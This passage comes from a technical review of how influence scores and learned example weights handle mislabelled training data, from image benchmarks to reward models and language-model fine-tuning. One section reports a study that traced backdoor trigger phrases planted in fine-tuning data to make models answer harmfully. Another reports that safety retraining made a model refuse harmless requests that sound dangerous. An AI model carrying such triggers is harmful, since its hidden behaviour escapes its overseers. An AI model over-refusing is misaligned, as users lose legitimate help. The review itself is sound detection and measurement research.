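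Meta-Weight-Net shows the largest gains over a simple baseline, on CIFAR-100 with uniform flips, but that comparison doesn't include random weights. Its lead at a 40% flip rate would shrink from 15.2 to 9.2 points if the baseline were the random weights with fine-tuning from the earlier study. The 9.2-point figure is approximate because the two studies used different training schedules.

| Method and source | Test | Gain over uniform weighting | Strongest simple baseline | Gain over that baseline |
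|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step weights, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 19.0 points | Random weights and fine-tuning | 0.4 points |
| One-step weights, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 10.7 points | Random weights and fine-tuning | 2.8 points |
| One-step weights, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% background | 27.2 points | Early stopping and fine-tuning | 1.5 points |
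| One-step weights, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 40% background | 21.5 points | Early stopping and fine-tuning | 4.1 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 21.2 points | Self-paced learning | 2.9 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 31.0 points | Fine-tuning | 5.3 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 16.6 points | Fine-tuning | 15.2 points |
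| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 27.8 points | D2L | 17.6 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20% to two classes | 13.5 points | Reed's method | 2.1 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% to two classes | 16.8 points | D2L | 3.7 points |
| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 20% to two classes | 13.4 points | Self-paced learning | 0.6 points |
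| Meta-Weight-Net, Shu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 40% to two classes | 15.6 points | Focal loss | 4.5 points |
| Influence-based removal, Vitel and Chhabra | GLUE, Llama-3.2 1B, 20% flipped | Win rates only | Random removal | None |
| Five rounds of weighting, Zhang and colleagues | Shortest path, linear model | 5.9% less regret | Trusted set only | 5.5% less regret |
| Five rounds of weighting, Zhang and colleagues | Shortest path, neural network | 1.4% more regret | Trusted set only | 2.1% more regret |

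## Results on naturally noisy labels and language-model data

Natural label errors are harder to study than labels flipped on purpose. Most images collected from the web have no verified label, so researchers can measure the final model's accuracy but often can't check whether the mislabelled examples received the low weights.

Influence weights can also improve accuracy by favouring training examples that suit the test data, even if every training label is correct. This can happen in tests on natural noise because the trusted set often resembles the test data more closely than the training data does. In tests with planted label flips, by contrast, the training, trusted and test examples usually all come from one dataset.

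### Human and web errors in image sets

*Influential Rank* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested influence-based removal on four image sets. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have known error rates because the original CIFAR labels exist for the same images. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping sites, and about 38% of the labels, which come from the sellers' text, are wrong. WebVision comes from web image searches, and about 20% of its labels are wrong. The paper used 50 of WebVision's classes.

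Their method starts from a trained network, which has probably memorised many wrong labels. It first uses Koh and Liang's formula to estimate how far each training image moves the parameters of the last layer. For images that move them more than average, it then measures how much their influence varies across trusted images of the same class. The idea is that a correct "cat" label affects predictions on all trusted cat images in much the same way, while a wrong one bends the class boundary, improving predictions on some cat images and worsening them on others.

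The method removes images whose influence varies widely within enough classes, trains the network for 20 more epochs, and repeats both steps once. The resulting classifier relabels the removed images, and a new network trains on the examples for which the classifier's confidence exceeds 80%. The table gives test accuracy with and without this procedure, for uniform weighting and for DivideMix, an existing method that combines loss-based selection with semi-supervised learning.

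| Dataset | Uniform weighting | With Influential Rank | DivideMix | With Influential Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 89.81% | 91.85% | 94.99% | 95.46% |
| CIFAR-10N, 18% wrong | 83.80% | 90.05% | 94.90% | 95.52% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 64.86% | 83.73% | 92.24% | 93.47% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 54.71% | 62.32% | 69.29% | 70.86% |
| Clothing1M | 69.21% | 72.80% | 74.23% | 74.90% |
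| WebVision | – | 72.64% | 76.24% | 77.88% |

The gain of almost 19 points on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N is partly due to a weak baseline, because the uniformly weighted network was taken from the last epoch, after it had memorised wrong labels. Training it for 40 more epochs raised its accuracy only to 66.92%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But early-learning regularisation, which discourages memorisation from the start, reached 86.07% without influence estimates.

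Some of the improvement also comes from removing and relabelling images, whatever score is used to choose which ones to remove. On the same dataset, Park and colleagues replaced influence with the training loss and kept the rest of the procedure. DivideMix's best accuracy rose from 92.15% to 92.83% with the loss and to 93.56% with influence, so the loss gave about half the gain that influence did.

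On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the method removed 1,011 of the 50,000 images, and accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.6%. This gain is larger than the one with 9% wrong labels, so something other than discounting errors is probably contributing. Park and colleagues suggest that removing isolated images smooths the class boundaries. The additional training could also explain the gain, since they tested longer ordinary training only on noisy data.

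The gains over DivideMix on the web datasets are small. On WebVision, the procedure added 1.64 points to the paper's own DivideMix run, but that run scored 1.08 points below the published result.

Shu and colleagues tested Meta-Weight-Net on Clothing1M, with 7,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. It reached 73.72% accuracy, compared with 68.94% for uniform weighting and 73.47% for the next best method. They did not fine-tune the uniformly weighted network on the 7,000 trusted images. In the planted-flip experiments, fine-tuning sometimes gave most of the improvement, so the 4.8-point gain over uniform weighting may overstate what the weights contribute.

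On Clothing1M, Meta-Weight-Net learned weights that first rose with the loss and then fell. Shu and colleagues interpret this as giving more weight to difficult but informative images and less to probable mistakes. With artificial uniform label flips, the weight only fell as the loss rose. The difference is plausible because natural data contains more correctly labelled images that are hard to classify, but nobody checked the labels of the images that received low weights.

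These image results are several years old. Ye et al. and Yang et al. have since used CIFAR-10N to compare influence scores with one another. The most extensive recent comparison with uniform weighting covered here uses language-model data.

### Reward models and their training data

In October 2026, Driss and colleagues tested metagradient weights on reward models, which score a language model's answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, with a label for the preferred one. If the model gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other a score of r₂, the loss is

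−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))]

The fraction in brackets is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. A model that always gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693, and a confident mistake produces a much higher loss. Unless stated otherwise, Driss and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, for one epoch. They used three sources of labels.

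| Source | Examples | Who chose the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 155,577 | Users of Arena, a website for comparing language models |
| Bot votes | 10,000 | Accounts that Arena flagged as bots or adversarial users |
| Gemini labels | 155,577 | The language model Gemini 3 Flash, judging the same answers as the human voters |

None of these sources has a verified list of errors. Human votes partly reflect taste, and a bot that votes at random still picks the better answer half the time. Gemini agreed with the human vote on 68% of the pairs, but some of the disagreements may be human mistakes.

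The two trusted sets are called Expert and STEM. Expert contains 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts, with another 547 for testing. STEM contains 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding, with another 6,796 for testing. Its labels come from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. Another 100 examples determined when to stop training.

With all the human votes as training data and STEM as the trusted set, the weights lowered the test loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. This means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the preferred answer rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. At 51.5%, the uniformly weighted model was therefore only slightly better than guessing on these questions.

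This experiment shows that weights can adapt a reward model to a new domain, which is how Driss and colleagues present it. It provides little evidence about mislabelled data, because STEM differs from ordinary Arena votes in topics and judges. The weights could have lowered the loss by favouring technical prompts, votes that rewarded correctness, or both, without identifying any mistaken votes.

### Comparison with selection and direct training

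Driss and colleagues compared their weights with three methods that score each example once and keep only the highest-scoring ones. They repeated the kept examples until the dataset reached its original size, so every model trained for the same number of steps. The table gives STEM test losses after training on human votes. The last column gives the share of kept pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, when the method kept only 10% of the data.

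| Method | Loss, keeping 10% | Loss, keeping 90% | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

Training on all the data with metagradient weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. Driss and colleagues report that the weights reduced loss by 15% relative to uniform weighting, which implies a loss of about 0.68 for uniform weighting. They ran each selection setting only once, but metagradient weights also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, by margins of 0.025 to 0.033.

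Keeping only 10% of the data made every selection method worse than guessing. People preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs in the full dataset, and TracIn's selection doubled that share. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to use length as a shortcut and then made confident mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions caused much less imbalance than TracIn but had a slightly higher loss.

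Weighting also took more computation. On about 77,000 human votes, it achieved a better trade-off between computation and loss than the other methods only after its fourth complete training run, when it had used 58.3 GPU-hours and reached a loss of 0.635. The estimates for the selection methods understate the computation they need, because they include one round of scoring and one retraining run but not the search for the best share of data to keep.

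A fair comparison must also let the uniformly weighted model use the trusted examples. Driss and colleagues describe a baseline that trains on the large dataset and then fine-tunes on trusted pairs. In the experiment they report, they instead divided a fixed number of STEM pairs between ordinary training and the trusted set, alongside about 33,000 human votes. They tried using all the pairs for training, using all of them to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights and the rest for training.

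The third option had the lowest test loss at all four budgets, from about 1,700 to 6,796 STEM pairs. A small trusted set was therefore more useful for choosing weights than as 250 additional training examples. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with an untouched uniform baseline, because every option used the same data. The result supports using weights alongside direct training rather than in place of it.

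### How far the weights recovered the damage from bots

To test low-quality data directly, Driss and colleagues mixed the 10,000 bot votes with 10,000 to 100,000 human votes, so bots supplied 50% to 9% of the training data. They used Expert as the trusted set. Bot votes harmed uniformly weighted models, especially when bots supplied a large share of the data. The learned weights restored performance in almost all the mixtures. The bot votes' weights also fell during training, although nothing in the method identified them as bot votes.

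The weights also lowered the Expert test loss when the training data contained only human votes, so part of the recovery probably didn't come from undoing the damage from bots.

Two datasets from the selection comparison help separate these effects. Both contain the same 30,000 human votes, but one also includes the 10,000 bot votes. With STEM as the trusted set, the weights beat the best selection method by 0.028 with the bots and by 0.025 without them, so most of their advantage over selection remained when the bots were absent. This comparison doesn't measure how much the bots harmed uniform weighting, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit over that baseline.

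The weights also overfitted the trusted set in the two mixtures with the most human votes (60,000 and 100,000), as they did with the full set of human votes and no bots.

### Model-written labels

Labels from a language model may contain more consistent errors than random votes, because the model can repeat the same preference across thousands of examples. The theory of systematic label flips predicts that adding more such data won't remove the error. Driss and colleagues tested this with 45,000 human votes and 110,000 Gemini labels on different prompts, again with Expert as the trusted set.

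Under uniform weighting, the human votes alone gave the lowest loss and the Gemini labels alone gave the highest. Adding the Gemini labels to the smaller human dataset therefore made performance worse. With learned weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human votes, and combining the two gave the lowest loss overall.

Of the reward-model experiments, this one comes closest to testing natural label noise, because the model-written labels replace human labels on the same kind of data. But the Expert test labels are also Arena votes. If Gemini prefers a correct answer and most voters prefer a more agreeable one, the method will treat Gemini's label as harmful. A lower loss therefore means better agreement with Arena voters, but doesn't necessarily mean that the weights found wrong labels.

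The Expert test set is also small, with only 547 pairs. If the losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard error of about 0.017. Comparing models on the same pairs reduces this uncertainty, but small differences between the mixtures could still be due to chance.

### Very short segments do much worse

To test very short segments, Driss and colleagues trained on about 30,000 human votes in batches of 128, so one pass took 234 steps. Taking derivatives through a single step performed much worse than taking them through the entire pass.

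The comparison is fairly controlled because the optimiser uses only the sign of each derivative and changes a weight by 0.1 at a time. Each example appears once per pass, so both versions can change its weight by at most 1.5 over the 15 passes. The single-step version therefore failed because its signs were less useful, not because its derivatives were smaller. Either an example's immediate effect was misleading or the single-step estimates were noisier.

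The test keeps the weights between passes and applies any change to an example's weight in the next pass, whereas the one-step algorithm of Ren and colleagues computes new weights for every batch and applies them immediately. The test is therefore not an exact repeat of that algorithm, but the result is still evidence that a single step is too short for judging preference data. Driss and colleagues suggest that short horizons may explain some earlier failures of example weighting.

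Differentiating through a whole run also seems unnecessary, since most of the experiments used 10 or 20 segments. On the full set of human votes, a tenth of a pass is about 120 steps.

### Transfer to larger models and other targets

The weights that Driss and colleagues learned with their 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained these models on 45,000 human votes and 5,000 STEM pairs. At every size, the STEM test loss was lower than with uniform weighting, both with separate weights and with the rule that predicts weights from text embeddings.

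The rule also beat uniform weighting at every model size on the full set of human votes. At the original model size, it performed about as well as separate weights. Since such a rule can't easily single out individual mistaken votes, much of the gain probably came from reweighting recognisable kinds of examples.

In the transfer test, one tenth of the original training set (5,000 pairs) comes from STEM, the same source as the trusted and test data, which makes those pairs especially easy to recognise. Giving them extra weight by hand might have achieved some of the same improvement, but a comparison with uniform weighting can't show how much.

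Another experiment more clearly separates the benefit of weighting from label errors. Driss and colleagues changed the target from predicting individual votes to ranking the language models that wrote the answers, and measured success by the rank correlation with a ranking based on the original votes.

| Training objective | Target for the weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict votes | None (uniform weighting) | 0.541 |
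| Predict votes | Predict votes | 0.565 |
| Rank models | None (uniform weighting) | 0.325 |
| Predict votes | Rank models | 0.625 |

Using the ranking to choose the weights worked best, although training directly for the ranking worked badly. Across nine other splits of the language models into training and test groups, the median correlations were 0.83 for uniform weighting, 0.88 for weights that targeted votes and 0.95 for weights that targeted the ranking. The improvement from 0.88 to 0.95 came from changing the target while keeping the same training labels. Weights can therefore produce large gains without identifying wrong labels.

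### Weights during language-model fine-tuning

Other 2026 studies use example weights to fine-tune language models on instructions or mathematics. Their main experiments neither add wrong labels nor identify ones already in the data. Large instruction datasets probably contain mistakes, but these results can't show whether the methods give lower weights to the examples that contain them.

In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang and colleagues tested their gradient-matching weights on about 270,000 instructions and responses from several public collections. All the selection methods used 5% of this data. The targets were MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and TyDiQA, which asks questions in 11 languages.

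| Model and test | Standard fine-tuning | LESS selection | Filter-then-Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU accuracy | 28.67% | 29.67% | 30.93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU accuracy | 46.59% | 45.98% | 46.23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TyDiQA F1 | 38.68 | 46.88 | 48.67 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, TyDiQA F1 | 41.14 | 43.57 | 44.82 |

The F1 score measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. LESS, which selects examples but gives them equal weight, already achieved most of the gain over standard fine-tuning on TyDiQA. On MMLU, Qwen did slightly better with standard fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training collection and MMLU both being general-purpose, which leaves selection less to add. Their explanation suggests that selection helps more by matching the training data to the target than by removing errors, because wrong answers should be harmful for either target.

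They also tried to isolate the effect of the weights on Llama and TyDiQA. The final F1 was 46.88 without weights and 48.67 with the full method. This gain of 1.79 is smaller than the full method's standard deviation across runs, which was 2.68. The results without weights are also identical to those for LESS, which scores examples individually, whereas the full method accounts for overlap between examples. The comparison may therefore change the selection rule as well as the weights.

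Weights calculated from raw gradients lowered the average final F1 from 47.01 to 45.69 and made it vary much more between runs. The full method adjusts the gradients to match Adam, the optimiser that trains the model. Adam rescales each parameter's update, so a raw gradient can predict the actual training step poorly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, have a different aim, which is to learn a new task without losing old abilities. They assume that no trusted set is available and calculate weights from losses. Each example's score is

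−λ × (loss under the original model) + (1 − λ) × (loss under the current model)

The weight grows exponentially with this score, and an additional term favours diverse examples. λ goes from 1 at the start of training to 0 at the end, so training first favours examples that the original model handles well, and later those that the current model still gets wrong.

When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on mathematics data, its general-ability score was 57.51% with this method and 49.51% with standard fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mathematics test was nearly the same, at 77.03% and 76.91%, so the benefit was almost entirely in preserving old abilities.

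In a single run, randomly reassigning the scores between examples lowered the average of general ability and mathematics accuracy from 67.29% to 65.12%, still above the 63.21% for standard fine-tuning. Almost half of the gain remained without the right score for each example, much as random weights had helped in the CIFAR experiments. Reversing the ranking lowered the average to 60.23%, so the scores contained useful information.

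The final phase could do harm when some labels are wrong. If the score is the current loss and the weight is proportional to its exponential, an example with a loss of 4 gets about 49 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Mislabelled examples that the model has not yet memorised would then gain weight late in training, when memorisation does the most harm. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between their scores and influence estimates that use a trusted set, but on a flower dataset without planted errors. The correlation could be much lower in a noisy dataset, where a high loss often means that the label is wrong.

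Liang and colleagues tested loss-based weights and influence-based selection in the same training framework, using 100,000 instruction examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU accuracy was 31.9% with ordinary training, 45.3% with loss-based weights and 45.0% with influence-based selection. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 39.4%, 42.9% and 45.2%. The ordinary Llama result is only about seven points above guessing on this four-choice test, so the larger gains on Llama may partly reflect a baseline that trained badly.

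On the larger Qwen3-14B, loss-based weights reached 72.24% on MMLU, compared with 69.54% for random selection. On a mathematics test, their advantage over random selection was only 0.8 points, compared with 5.6 for a method that matches the distribution of the target data.

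## Retraining tests: does changing a weight do what the score predicts?

An influence score predicts how much the loss will change if an example's weight changes. Researchers can test this directly by changing the weight, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one. This is a stricter test than checking whether mislabelled examples rank near the top or whether weighted training improves accuracy, because both can happen even when the predicted changes are inaccurate.

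Most uses of the score also go beyond what it was derived to predict. Koh and Liang's formula estimates the effect of a very small change to one example's weight, for a model already at the minimum of its training loss. A method for handling label noise may cut thousands of these weights to zero and keep them there for a whole training run.

A simple average shows how far the predicted effect of changing weights can be from the actual effect. Suppose we estimate a quantity whose true value is 0 by averaging n measurements, and a quarter of them wrongly read 1. The estimate is 0.25. According to the influence formula, removing one wrong measurement lowers the estimate by 0.75/n, so removing all n/4 of them should lower it by 0.1875. It actually falls by 0.25. The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing a quarter of the data reduces the curvature.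 If we instead double the weight of the wrong measurements, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1875, but the estimate rises by only 0.15 because the extra weight increases the curvature.

The predicted improvement in loss, however, is too large. If the trusted loss is ½θ², it starts at 0.031. Multiplying its slope, 0.25, by the predicted fall in the estimate gives a predicted improvement of 0.047, which is more than the starting loss. The scores still have the right signs, with every wrong measurement scored as harmful and every correct one as helpful.

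### Removing groups of examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence scores predict the effect of removing large groups of training examples from logistic regression models. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. They made the test difficult by choosing many groups whose members had similar features, similar gradients or a strong influence on the same test example. The summed influence scores still ranked the groups' effects well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes of those effects were often far off.

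The predicted effects were usually too small, as in the averaging example, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. These are the groups that a method for label noise is meant to find. A likely reason for the exception is that the loss curves upwards, so a straight line drawn from its current slope exaggerates how far it can fall.

Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to curvature calculated with the removed group still in the data. When they recalculated the Hessian without the group and took one step using the new Hessian, the result was close to full retraining on most of the datasets they checked. In the averaging example, this correction gives exactly 0.25. They could explain the accurate rankings only in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, and they constructed counterexamples in which the relationship does not hold. Stronger regularisation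 made the rankings more accurate.

In a dataset about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labelled, a rule's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. So you can't tell how reliable a label source is from its total influence.

### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence predictions with the results of retraining neural networks. For their smallest network, trained on the Iris dataset, they computed the exact Hessian, so errors in approximating it could not affect the result. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

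Larger networks were harder to predict. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, so the formula was probably accurate only for smaller changes.

The accuracy of the predictions also depended heavily on the test example. Validation influence averages over many trusted examples, which should reduce this problem. In the Iris test, Basu and colleagues ranked only the top sixth of the training examples. Ordering these correctly is harder than separating harmful examples from helpful ones, which is most of what a weighting method has to do.

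Retraining can be an unreliable reference too. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that the measured effects of removing single images were noisy, partly because of how the model had converged. Removing one image from more than a million may change the model less than the randomness of training does. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear, and examined both the scores and the metrics and procedures used to validate them.

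### What the scores approximate in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. They divide the difference between influence estimates and retraining results into five parts.

| Part of the gap | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the trained model, while retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum |
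| Proximity | Damping the Hessian keeps the parameters close to their current values |
| Non-convergence | If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even with no example removed |
| Linearisation | The formula extends a straight line from the current parameters |
| Solver | Methods such as LiSSA solve the equation only approximately |

For each model, the researchers removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured each part of the gap. The first three parts accounted for most of it on tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling.

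They then defined a quantity that leaves those three parts out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters θˢ and finds the θ that minimises

(average change in training predictions) − ε × (loss on the removed example) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set. With cross-entropy, it has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The second term pushes the model to unlearn one example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their previous values.

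The table shows how well influence scores correlated with three kinds of measured change in test loss, for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

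With 20 removals, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3, so the individual values in the two retraining columns mean little. The correlations in the PBRF column are consistently high, although LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models.

For a mislabelled example, the PBRF describes what would happen if a finished model unlearned that label but kept its other predictions, including any other wrong labels it had memorised. Example weights are supposed to stop the model from learning those labels during training. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, and it may well be, but agreement with the PBRF doesn't show that lowering weights during training will have the predicted effect. Removing many examples also makes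 the formula less accurate. As the share of removed data grew, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened.

Later methods are designed to account for more of the training process. Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE, which combines the influence formula with derivatives taken through the training steps and is more accurate when training has several stages.

### Different interventions give different rankings

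Two influence rankings can disagree even if both are exact. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an example's influence depends on which outcome we measure, how we change the example's weight and how the model trains afterwards. They varied these choices one at a time for a logistic regression on clothing images and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

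| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the loss and on the raw score of the true class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Removing an example and adding a weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Removing an example and adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| One update and five updates | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One update and the inverse-Hessian formula | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row is relevant to the one-step algorithm, whose scores approximate the effect of one update. Even in a convex model, that effect was almost unrelated to the predicted effect of training to a new minimum, which is consistent with short-horizon bias. The effects of one and five updates agreed closely, so looking a few steps further ahead changes little.

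For logistic regression, removing an example and giving it more weight had roughly opposite effects, as the formula assumes. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, each image normally has a weight of 0.00005, so adding 0.001 makes it count 21 times as much. The rankings still agreed well despite this large increase.

In the convolutional network, the agreement disappeared. At an added weight of 0.001, Li and colleagues found that the loss nearly always moved in the same direction whether an example gained or lost weight. After they reversed the sign for removal, the two effects had the same sign in only 5% of cases, when chance would give about half. The non-convergence gap may explain this. If the network had not finished training, the extra training could have changed the loss more than the change in weight did.

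### Three tasks for language models

Several of the same researchers had reported poor results for language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b and scored the training data with DataInf, LiSSA and plain gradient dot products. For comparison, they ranked examples by representation similarity, which compares a model's internal representations of two texts and needs no gradients.

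The first task was to trace a harmful answer back to 20 harmful training examples mixed with harmless ones. The second was to match each test item with training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. In the third, some training examples contained trigger phrases that made the model give harmful answers, and the methods had to find examples with the same trigger as the test item. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, as a range over both models.

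| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the training set | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the training set | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Ten grammatical transformations | 14.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 94.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger | 72.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

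When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, all three influence methods did worse on Llama2 than random guessing, which would be right 8% of the time.

Most of these results measure whether the methods find the examples that the researchers expected to matter, but an example from another class might actually have more influence. For the class-matching task, Li and colleagues also ran a retraining test, fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. For emotions and grammar, models trained on examples selected by influence were less accurate than those trained on examples selected by similarity. For arithmetic, every method's selection worked about as well as the full training set.

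Li and colleagues give three explanations for the poor results, the first of which is approximation error. They argue that a fine-tuned language model has a low-rank Hessian, meaning that the loss is flat in most directions, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction does almost nothing. LiSSA did give nearly the same results as plain dot products in most of the tests. But a low-rank Hessian isn't enough by itself to make the correction negligible. With damping of 0.1, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 10 in a flat direction and by 0.9 in a direction with curvature 1, and the gradients may lie mostly in the curved directions.

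Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods had low and unstable accuracy across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. This fits the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues described.

Li and colleagues argue that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 90.7 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.2 with the harmless data. This is weak evidence against influence scores, because the scores also depend on the direction of the movement, and two movements of equal length can have very different effects on the loss.

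Vitel and Chhabra reply that these tests used the default settings, which average scores over all layers, so positive and negative scores can cancel out. In their own tests with flipped labels, choosing particular layers and combining the scores by rank or by voting often worked better. Their combined scores also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. Poor results with one setting therefore don't rule out better ones with another, but Vitel and Chhabra used different tasks from Li and colleagues.

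### Deleting, doubling and rewriting influential examples

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested weight changes directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four language models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B). The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. None of the experiments involved label noise.

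One retraining test used EK-FAC to estimate how each training example affected the probability of suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions. It selected the 2.5% of examples with the most helpful scores and the 2.5% with the most harmful. For each group, the model was retrained with the examples either deleted (weight 0) or counted twice (weight 2). Every run used the same starting model and training data order, and random groups served as a comparison.

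If the scores were right, deleting harmful examples or doubling helpful ones should have made the models abstain more often, and the opposite changes should have made them abstain less. The effects were weak and inconsistent throughout training, and some were the opposite of what the scores predicted. Tests with other weights found no consistent relationship between the size of the weight change and its effect.

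Luo and colleagues then kept the same examples at their normal weight but replaced the responses with abstentions, which made all four models abstain more often. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
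| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. After learning from the rewritten abstentions, the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

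The larger effects don't confirm the influence predictions. Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so it tests something other than a change in weight, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. In a training set of ordinary size, it also adds hundreds or thousands of new abstentions. The comparison with random examples is more informative, because it shows that rewriting had an unusually large effect when the examples were chosen by score.

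Safety training on OLMo2-7B gave similar results. On one test of harmful requests, the unmodified model scored 0.792, where higher is safer. Deleting either the supposedly helpful examples or the supposedly harmful ones gave 0.784. Doubling the helpful group gave 0.779, and doubling the harmful group gave 0.784. Rewriting the helpful group's responses as refusals raised the score to 0.880, but the model did much worse on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

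Choosing examples to rewrite by influence score did not always work better than choosing them at random. When Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to discourage refusal, the score on the same test of harmful requests fell to 0.334 with the helpful group and to 0.346 with random examples. On several other safety tests, the helpful group had a clearly larger effect.

### Removing the evidence before pretraining

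Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues reversed the usual order of the test in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They first used retraining to find which data mattered, then checked whether influence scores identified it. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the full data and once without the sentences their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong.

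Filtering greatly reduced accuracy on some grammatical patterns. For words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative sentence, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts from Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so most of the facts the model knew did not depend on the removed sentences alone.

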